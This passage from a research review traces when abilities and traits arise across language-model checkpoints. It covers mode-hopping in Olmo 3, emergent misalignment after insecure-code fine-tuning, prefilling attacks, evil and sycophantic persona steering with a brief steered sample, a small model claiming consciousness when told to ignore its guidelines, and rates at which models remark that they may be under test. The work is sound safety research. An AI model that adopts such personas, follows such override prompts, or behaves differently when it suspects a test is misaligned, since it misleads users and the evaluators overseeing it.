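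The results were similar but weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, and depended more on the training settings. The experiments are good evidence that a model can acquire extractive structures in this way, but they simulate pretraining with a few hundred artificial sentences. Feng and colleagues also used only one intermediate checkpoint of OLMo 7B, the last before the final lowering of the learning rate. The model had the ability at that checkpoint, but they did not look for its onset. If their explanation is right, each kind of inference may have its own onset, because a model can't learn to use facts of a certain kind until it knows some facts of that kind.

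### Concepts the base model already has

Some out-of-context reasoning may rely on simpler mechanisms. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studied two tests that other researchers later applied to checkpoints. In one, a model learns the distances and directions between real cities and an unnamed "City 12345", then has to name that city. In the other, it learns the outputs of an unnamed Python function for various inputs, then has to describe the function.

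Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When these were confined to a single layer, they mostly added the same direction to the activations, whatever the text. Training one such direction from scratch, with no other change to the model, also produced out-of-context reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents the city or function, and that fine-tuning steers the code name towards that representation. The result again depended on the fine-tuning setup, since the model failed both tests almost entirely when additional weights were trained in every layer.

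If fine-tuning relies on concepts the base model already has, the way the model represents them should affect what it can learn. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with 70 relations. For the relation between a place and its continent, for example, they assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, fine-tuned models to associate Paris with "crab", and checked whether the models also associated Munich with "crab". Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the continent from the model's representation of each place.

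The probe's accuracy predicted which relations would generalise, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 in each of 11 models, including Olmo 3 7B. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Mehri and Schütze didn't follow any model through pretraining. But the probe doesn't require fine-tuning the model, so researchers could apply it to every checkpoint in a series with little compute and see at which checkpoint the concepts needed for a given inference become readable.

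### Abilities that come and go in Olmo 3

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive checkpoint study of out-of-context reasoning, found that the ability did not rise steadily over pretraining. The study tested pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) and Apertus (8B and 70B). It left out midtraining, so all the checkpoints of a given model had trained on random samples of the same mixture of text. Six of the tests use prompts alone, and each contrasts a shallow answer with one the model has to work out.

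| Test | Prompt | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Examples in which good reviews are "negative" and bad ones "positive" | The usual label | The flipped label |
| Repeated answers | Algebra examples that all have the answer 83 | 83 | The correct solution |
| Successive answers | Sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 | The next number | The correct result |
| Plausible statements | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then a surprising truth | False | True |
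| Intuitive answers | Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | The tempting answer | The reasoned answer |
| Personas | About 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Unconnected details | Details that fit the figure |

In the successive-answers test, the model sees the examples 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then has to solve 68 − 60. Continuing the pattern gives 4, while subtracting gives 8. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each checkpoint is less than 0.4% of the model's pretraining away from the next.

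Wen and colleagues call such swings *mode-hopping* and found them in all six tests. The smaller Olmo model swung less on some tasks because it hardly ever gave the intended answer. For instance, when the examples in a letter-counting task all had the same answer, its score stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. In one of the persona tests, the prompt contained facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the 32B model named him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as who his doctor was, moved between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Each figure was based on only five test questions, so a change on one of them could move the score by 20 points or more, which makes the range less striking.

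Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints on the city and function tests that Wang and colleagues had studied. Out-of-context reasoning appeared and disappeared between checkpoints on these tests too. They suspect that the representations needed for the tests break down and recover during pretraining, but they did not examine the representations directly.

### Possible explanations for the swings

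Noisy evaluation, the simplest explanation for the swings, seems unlikely because it would also affect ordinary tests. Accuracy was stable across checkpoints on ten common datasets, including sentiment classification, word problems and general knowledge. In most of the six tests, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so the swings there can't come from wrongly formatted answers. They also averaged every result over four random seeds.

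All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to cause the swings either, because they remained when the score was the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers. But a modest change in log-odds can produce a large change in probability when the two answers are closely matched. If the log-odds of the right answer fall from 2 to −2, its probability drops from 88% to 12%. Plotting log-odds would show how large the underlying changes are.

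Another possibility is that training continually bounces between nearby settings of the weights. Wen and colleagues trained a checkpoint for one more update, using various batch sizes and learning rates, and the answers barely changed. This rules out jitter from one update to the next but not slower drift, since neighbouring public checkpoints are thousands of updates apart. They also averaged the weights of five successive checkpoints, which should cancel much of any back-and-forth movement. The swings became smaller but did not disappear.

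Their explanation is that shallow and general solutions compete for limited space in the network, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. To test this, they continued training an intermediate 32B checkpoint on different selections of its pretraining data. When they used a random selection, the model's score on the successive-answers test kept swinging. When they used text that had led the model to continue number patterns in the original run, it settled into continuing the pattern, and when they used text that had led it to do arithmetic, it settled into calculating. This is the best evidence for their account because they intervened on the data, but they call the experiment preliminary, and it covered only one test.

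"Mode" may be a misleading word, since a checkpoint that generalises on one task often doesn't on another. With flipped labels, the correlation between results on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic classification it was near zero. Results on paraphrased versions of the same reviews did rise and fall together. The swings therefore seem to reflect separate competitions between many specific cues and rules, though the correlations were higher in larger models.

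General measures of complexity didn't identify the checkpoints that generalised well. Wen and colleagues tried the effective rank of the activations and several related measures, choosing whichever layer worked best for each. The average correlations with performance were between 0.35 and 0.56, but a random measure reached 0.4 under the same selection. Checkpoints that generalised well could have a high or low effective rank, even in the same layer.

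### Do the differences survive post-training?

These differences would matter little for finished models if post-training erased them. Wen and colleagues gave the same post-training to two Olmo 3 32B checkpoints that had differed consistently across their tests, a strong one at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion.

After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After a separate training run on 49,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's post-training data and 1,000 safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and leaves the model to continue. The later checkpoint resisted 21%.

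The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint also did better than nearby checkpoints and the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining. Further training improved performance on material similar to the post-training data, but not on these two measures. This matters for safety because two checkpoints with similar loss and ordinary benchmark scores can respond very differently to the same safety training. But Wen and colleagues picked the pair for their contrast, so the gap between them is probably larger than it would be for two checkpoints chosen at random.

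### Emergent misalignment and its robustness

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in GPT-4o in 2025. Like out-of-context reasoning, it depends on a model generalising from its fine-tuning data to situations absent from that data.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 checkpoints on the same insecure code and measured how this changed the probability each gave to misaligned answers. The probability rose at some checkpoints and fell slightly at others, and the direction of the change switched repeatedly during pretraining. Taken at face value, this means the same fine-tuning makes a model more dangerous or slightly safer depending on the starting checkpoint.

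There are good reasons for caution about the switches in sign. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) measure the effect as the difference between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the same model fine-tuned on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. By this measure, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it under both random seeds. Three others, including a 30B base model, showed it under only one seed. In models the size of Olmo 3, the average effect of insecure code may therefore be so close to zero that small variations could easily change its sign. Wen and colleagues' use of four seeds reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

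The length of fine-tuning matters too. When Schreiber and Goldstein did find emergent misalignment, it appeared late, after the models had acquired on average 93% of their final coding skill. Fine-tuning every pretraining checkpoint for the same number of steps could take some past that point and leave others just short of it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found the effect brittle in other ways. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model misaligned, and as few as 40 safe examples realigned it. Further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again whenever they returned to risky advice. An abrupt turn in the direction of the trained weights, which earlier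 work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not coincide with the change in behaviour. They studied only one model. They conclude that emergent misalignment is real but that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models and finds no clear relation between size and susceptibility, which ranges from almost none to nearly the maximum. Qwen3.8-27B was almost unaffected, possibly because LoRA has less influence on its unusual architecture. A model may therefore look resistant because the fine-tuning method hardly changed it.

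Some evidence also suggests that the starting model shapes the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared 32B Qwen 2.5 models question by question. The base model's harmlessness scores correlated at about 0.3 with the scores after harmful fine-tuning, and activations recorded before that fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and artificial tasks, and found that the effects of harmful fine-tuning on a hard task spread more widely when pretraining had included more of the "misaligned" version of the tasks. The spread, measured relative to the change on the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. These results make real differences between pretraining checkpoints plausible, even if the switches in sign are weak evidence for them.

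### Dating an ability that disappears and returns

An ability that repeatedly appears and disappears during pretraining has no single onset. Its first appearance is little evidence that a later checkpoint has it. The usual definition puts the onset just after the last failure, so the result depends on how many checkpoints researchers test.

Suppose an ability is present at a random 70% of checkpoints throughout pretraining, including the final one. The final unbroken run of successes then averages about 3.3 checkpoints. If onset means the start of that run, it falls on average at about 88% of pretraining with 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and at about 99% with 200. Binary search fails in this case, and testing more checkpoints pushes the measured onset towards the end of training, although it normally makes a date more precise.

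For such abilities, it is more informative to report the first appearance, the share of checkpoints above the threshold in each stretch of training, and the longest gap. If that share rises from 10% to 90% over pretraining, the model has clearly become more capable, even though the change has no single date.

Comparisons between training stages can also mislead, because many studies use a single base model to represent all of pretraining. If an ability is temporarily weak at that checkpoint, it will seem to begin in SFT even though it had been present on and off for trillions of tokens. Testing several late pretraining checkpoints and reporting the range would expose the problem, but for out-of-context reasoning this requires fine-tuning each checkpoint.

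The underlying structure may be more stable than the ability. In the persona test, the 32B model kept recognising the historical figure but answered further questions only intermittently, which suggests that the concept persisted while the model's use of it varied. Applying Mehri and Schütze's probe to the checkpoints that failed the city test would help show whether the concept of the city had become unreadable or the model had only stopped using it.

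## Persona and harmfulness directions at successive pretraining checkpoints

Researchers can follow directions for character traits through pretraining without fine-tuning any checkpoints, so their onset is easier to date than that of out-of-context reasoning. The onset dates from two studies of Olmo 3 7B look far apart. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found working directions for harmful personas after about 13 billion tokens. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) extracted directions for harmful requests, which became useful for steering only from about 420 billion tokens.

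### Extracting a persona direction from a base model

Researchers usually find a persona direction in a chatbot by telling it in a system prompt to behave in a certain way. A base model hasn't learned to follow such instructions, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave it text to continue. Each prompt describes a man called Alex and then begins a sentence about him. For the evil persona, one description has Alex planning other people's suffering, and its opposite has him devoted to their wellbeing. The sentence the model completes might begin with Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet.

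They combined 20 such openings with five versions of each description. A judge model gave every continuation two scores from 0 to 100, one for how clearly it expressed the intended character and one for coherence, and they kept only those above 50 on both. The persona direction is the difference between the average activations for the two descriptions, taken at one layer over the words the model wrote.

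They tested each direction by steering the same checkpoint with it while the model continued 20 new openings with no description of Alex's character. They measured the effect as the rise in the judge's trait score over the unsteered model. One opening was about how Alex would deal with business competitors. After 21 billion tokens of pretraining, the unsteered model continued it with a bland remark about products, while the steered model wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them.

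A large push in any direction could disturb a model's output, so the controls were random directions and directions computed after shuffling the "evil" and "kind" labels. The real directions had effects 3 to 10 times as large as those of the controls.

### When the four directions appear

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 17 checkpoints, 11 of them from the first 210 billion tokens. Besides evil, they studied sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. They couldn't extract any of the four directions at 4.2 or 8.4 billion tokens, but three worked at 12.6 billion.

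Their results also allow a stricter date, a lasting onset with statistical significance as the threshold.

| Persona | First significant effect | Significant at every later checkpoint | Effect in the final base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion tokens | From 29.4 billion | +16.5 points |
| Sycophantic | 12.6 billion | From 126 billion | +16.2 |
| Impolite | 12.6 billion | From 12.6 billion | +38.1 |
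| Humorous | 29.4 billion | From 2.97 trillion | +5.3 |

The stricter dates are probably too late for evil and sycophancy. Their effects were positive at every checkpoint from 12.6 billion tokens onwards, and with only 20 test openings a real effect can miss significance by chance. Humour seems to have developed later, since its effect was mostly under 3 points during the first 1.25 trillion tokens. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is common and behaviourally simple in web text, whereas humour requires language skills the model was still acquiring.

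For the other three personas, 12.6 billion tokens is an upper bound on the onset. The method requires the model to write coherent text in character, which it couldn't do at 4.2 billion tokens. But a model might well distinguish cruelty from kindness in text it reads before it can write convincingly about either. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call their date a "lower bound", but they mean that the directions may have formed earlier, which makes it an upper bound. At 8.4 billion tokens, the model's continuations for the evil persona were coherent enough but not evil enough. That is slightly better evidence that the direction was missing, though it could also mean that the model had the concept but couldn't yet sustain the character.

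They repeated the study on Apertus 8B, starting from its first public checkpoint at 210 billion tokens. The evil and impolite directions already had a significant effect at that checkpoint, while the sycophantic direction first had one at 630 billion. This supports the broad claim that such directions form early in more than one model family. It can't confirm an onset at 12.6 billion tokens, because the evil and impolite directions could have formed at any point before the first checkpoint.

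The content of a persona can also change while its label stays the same. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a model to sort the evil continuations into four kinds, taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm in response to a wounded ego, harm for an ideal, and sadism. Sadism became more common early in pretraining in both model families. The trend is tentative because the human check of the model's sorting included only six cases of sadism. If the trend is real, the evil direction at 13 billion tokens captures a somewhat different trait from the one at 6 trillion.

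### How well early directions steer the finished assistant

The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, though this was still far above chance. The similarity rose steadily over pretraining, with most of the change coming early.

They also extracted the evil direction from the final base model in two other ways, by having it continue a dialogue or a short story. The three resulting directions had similarities below 0.5 to one another, yet each made the model more evil in all three kinds of text. Even a single checkpoint therefore has several usable evil directions, which may partly explain why the similarity between early and late directions is only 0.3.

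Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran a more demanding test of whether early directions work on the finished assistant. They applied the base model's directions to Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a chat version that went through its own SFT, DPO and RLVR. The table shows how much the trait score (out of 100) rose, by the age of the checkpoint that supplied the direction.

| Persona | 12.6 billion tokens | 210 billion | 2.97 trillion | Final base model |
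|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +0.1 | +5.2 | +4.8 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +4.7 | +9.0 | +11.1 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | +0.8 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) | +6.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | No direction | +0.2 | +1.3 | +1.2 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that directions from early pretraining still steer the fully trained model. Their results support this more clearly for sycophancy than for evil or impoliteness. The earliest evil direction has a statistically significant effect, but of only 0.09 points out of 100, and no impolite direction has a significant effect until nearly 3 trillion tokens into pretraining.

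This weakness is partly geometric. A push of fixed length along a direction with a similarity of 0.3 to the final direction moves the activations only 30% as far along that final direction. If the effect were proportional to that movement, the earliest evil direction would have produced about 0.3 × 11.3 = 3.4 points. The actual effect is much smaller, perhaps because the Instruct model's behavior changes little until the push towards evil is strong enough.

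Apertus shows a similar delay for impoliteness. Directions extracted from checkpoints in the first 2.1 trillion tokens raised the trait in the finished assistant by less than 10 points, while those from 2.94 trillion tokens raised it by 29. In both families, impoliteness directions had begun to transfer well by 3 trillion tokens, which is about half of Olmo 3's pretraining but only a fifth of Apertus's. The similar token count may be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only one trait and two models.

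The early model may already have had the concept even if transfer is weak. Stecher and colleagues found that features can keep responding to the same tokens while their directions rotate, and the same could be true of personas. The transfer test shows when a direction reaches roughly its final form, which can be trillions of tokens after the direction first works in its own checkpoint.

DPO accounts for most of the resistance to harmful directions. Steering with the direction from the final base checkpoint raised the evil score by 24.0 points in the SFT model, 12.6 after DPO and 11.3 after RLVR. The increases for impoliteness were 20.0, 10.3 and 9.6. The increase for sycophancy shrank much less, from 9.8 to 7.7 and then 7.1. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the drop at DPO to preference pairs that penalise harmful content, but they didn't test this by training on different pairs.

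They also conclude that SFT suppresses impoliteness, because a direction extracted from the SFT model raised impoliteness by only 2.5 points. But the direction from the final base model raised it by 20 points in the same SFT model, at a different layer and with stronger steering. SFT may have left the model capable of rudeness but too polite to produce good examples for extracting the direction.

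### Seven categories of harm and the untrained model

Pace and colleagues recorded Olmo 3 7B's activations while it processed harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They did this separately for discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The method doesn't require the model to generate text, so it gives a direction at any checkpoint, including the untrained network. They used 39 checkpoints, from step 0 to the finished Instruct model.

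Used as probes, the directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 on the untrained model. A network with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but it still gives each token its own arbitrary vector. If "steal" is common in the harmful requests and "recipe" in the harmless ones, the average vectors for the two sets differ before any training, and a probe can use that difference to classify new requests from the same datasets.

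Pace and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut. When they had a language model rewrite the test prompts with different vocabulary, the untrained model's scores for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but those for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. Matched test sets from other researchers' earlier work worked better. Their harmless prompts are harmful ones with the dangerous content replaced and the sentence structure kept, so a request for help building a bomb might become one for help building a birdhouse. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* reports that the untrained model scored about 0.5 to 0.7 on these sets, and that scores then rose fairly steadily with training. Paraphrasing the harmless prompts as well, which changed their sentence structure, brought back the high scores at early checkpoints.

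The unmatched test would therefore place the onset at step 0, which is meaningless. Probes for evaluation awareness could have the same problem. Pace and colleagues found that a probe for true and false statements about cities started much lower and rose during pretraining, so the size of the problem depends on the dataset.

Shuffling the labels can rule out a bias in the extraction procedure, but it can't detect a difference between the datasets that is unrelated to harm. When Pace and colleagues assigned "harmful" and "harmless" at random and repeated the extraction 20 times, the average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The results varied more between runs at later checkpoints, so a single shuffled run could have a high AUROC by luck.

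The directions for the harm categories never merged into one, and the privacy direction stayed separate from the others throughout training. This arrangement was already partly visible in the untrained model, so it must come partly from the wording of the prompts. The changes over training were nearly the same for every category, and the average activations for harmless requests changed similarly. Much of the movement in a harmfulness direction therefore probably reflects a reorganisation of the whole network.

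### Whether the two dates conflict

Pace and colleagues steered the finished Instruct model with six directions from different points in training. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its output incoherent, and even after rescaling they gave no reliable control. Those from around step 100,000 onwards had modest and predictable effects. Olmo 3 7B's pretraining uses about 4.2 million tokens per step, so step 100,000 comes after about 420 billion tokens, 33 times as far into pretraining as the first persona directions.

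The gap may come from sparse sampling. Pace and colleagues describe the six checkpoints they used for steering only as representative. They also used six to compare the seven categories: step 0 (the untrained network), step 100,000 (420 billion tokens), step 900,000, one each from midtraining and long-context training, and the Instruct model. If they steered with the same six, they tried no directions from between step 0 and step 100,000, and the directions could have become usable at any point in that interval. However, they refer to failures at the earliest checkpoints, in the plural, so they may have tried at least one other early direction.

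The results are compatible even in that case, because the early persona date comes from steering each checkpoint with its own direction, while Pace and colleagues steered the finished assistant. The comparable persona results are in the transfer table, where early directions had little effect. At 415 billion tokens, almost exactly step 100,000, the evil direction raised the Instruct model's score by 2.1 points and the sycophantic one by 7.2, while the impolite one had no significant effect. Both studies therefore suggest that directions exist early but that most become useful for controlling the assistant much later.

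Another test by Pace and colleagues, which used a direction from one checkpoint as a probe on all the others, supports the same conclusion. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got worse after post-training, while those from about step 80,000 (335 billion tokens) onwards worked both during pretraining and after post-training. This test used the unmatched prompts, so word-level shortcuts may have affected the results.

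The two kinds of direction also represent different things. Adding an evil persona direction makes a model write more cruelly. When Pace and colleagues steered the Instruct model towards "harmful", it refused more requests (in some cases nearly all, compared with about 31% without steering). Their direction seems to represent that the *request* is harmful, which leads the assistant to decline it. Steering the other way reduced refusals only slightly, so refusal must also depend on other things.

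### Fragility as a measure after probe accuracy saturates

Even a well-designed probe soon reaches its maximum score and then can't show further development. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports this problem with sentence pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The study used 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1B version of OLMo 2. Averaged over the layers, probe accuracy was 59% before training, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to 94% by step 4,000 and hardly changed over the next 32,000 steps.

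Reblitz-Richardson proposes measuring how much random noise a probe can tolerate. After training the probe on clean activations, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise of increasing size *σ* to the test activations. The critical noise *σ*\* is the smallest size tested at which accuracy falls below 60%. A low *σ*\* means the representation is fragile.

Suppose every example lies at a distance *m* from the probe's boundary, on the correct side. Noise leaves an example on that side with probability Φ(*m*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability falls to 60% when *σ* is about 3.9*m*. If *m* doubles during training, the noise needed to lower accuracy to 60% doubles too, so this measure detects the wider separation even though accuracy on clean activations stays at 100%.

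But *m* also doubles when all the activations double in size, even though the representation is no clearer. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of the activations at each layer and checkpoint, the critical noise barely changed between steps 4,000 and 36,000, going from 13.8 to 15.0. The raw value had fallen from 18.3 to 4.7, which made the model's moral representations look more fragile. Late layers also seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones before scaling, but only about twice as robust after it.

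Reblitz-Richardson recommends scaled noise for comparisons between layers but allows raw noise for comparisons between checkpoints at a fixed layer. Raw noise seems unsafe to me there too, because the apparent decline over training was a comparison between checkpoints, and it disappeared when the noise was scaled. I would scale the noise in both kinds of comparison when using fragility to estimate when a property emerges.

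With that correction, fragility showed little change after accuracy levelled off. It was more useful for comparing training data. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of an early checkpoint on fables, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 74% to 75% in all three. The scaled critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on moral statements, and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The difference between the copies trained on moral statements and on fables was barely statistically significant, so it needs replication.

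A harder probing task gave a more informative estimate of the onset. Each pair of sentences describes the same action but changes its moral meaning through context. For example, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three types of pair and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of the distinguishing words. Accuracy was near chance at the start, rose between steps 2,000 and 9,000, and levelled off at about 82%. A classifier given only which words were present, without their order, reached about 60%.

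That rise occurs between about 4 billion and 19 billion tokens, while morally loaded single words were already separable at about 2 billion. The first persona directions in Olmo 3 appear within the same range, at 12.6 billion tokens. The models differ in size and training data, so the match is only approximate. It still makes the early appearance of persona directions more believable, because a model that can already distinguish a kind lie from a cruel one has much of what it needs to describe an evil character.

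### Representing cruelty and being disposed to it

The persona selection model predicts an evil direction in a base model, because a model has to represent cruelty to predict text about cruel people. Such a direction would appear even in a model with no disposition to behave cruelly.

The final base model has the internal structure and the latent capability for evil behaviour, but shows almost none of it unprompted. When a prompt described Alex as evil or as kind, 72% of the resulting pairs of continuations passed the filter for character and coherence. Without a description or steering, the model's average score for evil was 1.6 out of 100.

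Steering changes what the base model writes, but the resulting text is about Alex. One steered continuation scored 94.8 for evil by describing Alex as a perfect psychopath who tortures people for fun. A model without any cruel tendencies could write this if something in its activations indicated that the story called for a cruel character. The Instruct model answers users directly, so cruelty in its replies is closer to a disposition of the assistant. The earliest evil direction had almost no effect on those replies.

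Later papers sometimes conclude more from the early date than it supports. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites the date as support for the claim that pretraining establishes a space of personas early and later stages preserve it. The four directions do appear in pretraining and persist in some form, but they rotate a long way, and the humour direction takes trillions of tokens to become reliable. Four traits are also a small sample of the characters a model can play.

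Directions can still help detect a disposition if researchers measure where a model's activations lie along them without steering. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the extraction method for chatbots, used them to monitor changes in the assistant's character during use and to predict how training would shift it. The same measurement across checkpoints would show whether a base model drifts towards evil on neutral prompts or only becomes better at representing it. Researchers could also record the least steering needed to produce cruel replies at each checkpoint. If that amount shrank over training while the quality of the direction stayed the same, the model would be getting closer to cruelty, which researchers can't learn just from when the direction first appears.

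## Situational awareness from base model to reinforcement learning

Just as a base model can write a cruel character without being cruel, it can write a chatbot's lines without taking itself to be a chatbot. Berglund and colleagues account for this distinction in their definition of situational awareness, which requires a model to apply what it knows about language models to itself. A simple way to look for this is to ask successive checkpoints about themselves and see what kind of speaker their answers portray.

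### What base models write about themselves

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, tested 34 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 32 of OLMo 2 1B, and then OLMo 2 after SFT, after DPO and at release. The questions covered ten statements about inner life, each in five framings, including a plain question and answer and a story in which someone puts the question to a chatbot. Each checkpoint generated 1,250 continuations. Most of the framings only require a model to continue a text, so a base model can attempt them without having learned to follow instructions.

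Only 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations (0.15%) contained a first-person statement of being an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and found that every one was accidental. The model usually answered as a person, such as someone discussing meditation. This is unsurprising because its training text predates the spread of chatbot transcripts.

OLMo 2's pretraining data included text about chatbots, and the model learned early to write about AIs. Across all continuations, 29% referred to an AI in the third person, but few included a first-person statement of being one. These first-person statements were absent after 1 billion tokens and present by 147 billion. They then stayed between about 0.5% and 3.6% of continuations for the rest of pretraining, with no upward trend over trillions of further tokens. The story framing produced 74% of them, and the rate in answer to a plain question was 0.8%.

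Šekrst reasonably argues that if the base model simply lacked the skill, the rate should have risen as the model improved. But people wrote most of the questions and answers on the web, so a good text predictor should answer as a person regardless of what it has learned about itself. The flat curve shows when the behaviour appears unprompted, and leaves open whether another method could draw out self-locating knowledge earlier.

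The change came with SFT. The table gives the share of continuations in which OLMo 2 1B described itself as an AI, with and without the chat template (the markers that show whose turn it is).

| Stage | With chat template | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Final base model | – | 1.8% |
| SFT | 31.1% | 7.1% |
| DPO | 33.5% | 5.5% |
| Released model (after RLVR) | 33.8% | 5.2% |

When Šekrst gave the same trained model plain text to continue, it behaved much more like the base model. The new self-description therefore appears mostly in the Assistant's turn in a chat, as the persona selection model would predict.

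Šekrst also counted phrases in the training data. "As an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a public collection that approximates OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the SFT data. At those rates, the phrase would have appeared roughly 1,100 times in four trillion tokens of pretraining and about 1,700 times in one pass through the SFT data. These counts are similar, so repetition alone can't explain the jump. The phrase's frequency, which is about 9,500 times as high in the SFT data, and its placement there in the Assistant's own turn are more likely to matter.

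Even the released model's self-description was unstable. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, it denied it in 23 of 25 attempts, but when told to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with river walks and morning birdsong. A model that applied its information about language models to itself would be unlikely to do that. However, these are very small models, and larger ones with more post-training may be more consistent.

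Earlier evidence from larger models also pointed to post-training. In 2024, Laine and colleagues introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests whether a model can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour, tell a test from real use and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. Among the 16 models they compared, chat models did better than their base models on this dataset but not on general knowledge. Because the comparison used only finished models, it could not separate the effects of SFT from those of later stages, or new knowledge from a new willingness to answer as an AI.

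### Mentions of testing in Olmo 3

Evaluation awareness is easier to follow through training because a reasoning model sometimes writes that it may be in a test. Bharadwaj and Kirk gave checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests from five safety benchmarks, with eight responses to each. A judge model read each chain of thought and counted the response only if it could quote a passage in which Olmo considered that it might be under evaluation.

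The five pretraining checkpoints tested ranged from the untrained network to step 656,000. Early checkpoints couldn't produce a chain of thought in the required format, so a count of zero mentions of a test is uninformative there. The share of responses in the right format rose from 0% to 68% over pretraining. By the end, the model had plenty of opportunity to mention a test, so its low rate of 1.2% is informative.

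The rate was still low in the released base model, where SFT starts. Sahoo and colleagues argue that situational awareness should rise once reasoning traces enter the data, but midtraining had already added billions of tokens of such traces with no large effect on what the model wrote about testing. The argument could still hold for the model's internal representations.

The rate was high at every SFT checkpoint and declined slightly during SFT. Most of the rise must therefore have come early in SFT, before the first checkpoint that Bharadwaj and Kirk tested. The rate fell sharply at the single DPO checkpoint, then rose again across ten RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3.1, the version with the longer reinforcement learning run. Between steps 50 and 2,300, it rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts, and by a factor of about 1.5 on average across all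 five benchmarks.

The absolute rate of remarks about testing depended heavily on the prompts. Short, bare requests for something harmful drew many more than Fortress did. The rate rose and fell in roughly the same way on every benchmark during RLVR, which suggests that training was changing a general tendency that each benchmark triggers to a different degree. A threshold such as 5% could therefore give a different onset on each benchmark for the same model.

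### Remarks copied from other models

DeepSeek R1 generated the SFT responses to the safety prompts that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined, and its outputs sometimes include comments that a prompt looks like a test. To see how many such comments Olmo 3 had been trained to imitate, Bharadwaj and Kirk ran the same judge on the responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and DPO data. They used the datasets released for the 7B model, although they had tested the 32B.

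| Response | Written by | Share that mention testing |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | DeepSeek R1 | 21% |
| DPO, preferred | Qwen 3 32B | 8% |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen 3 0.6B | 1.6% |

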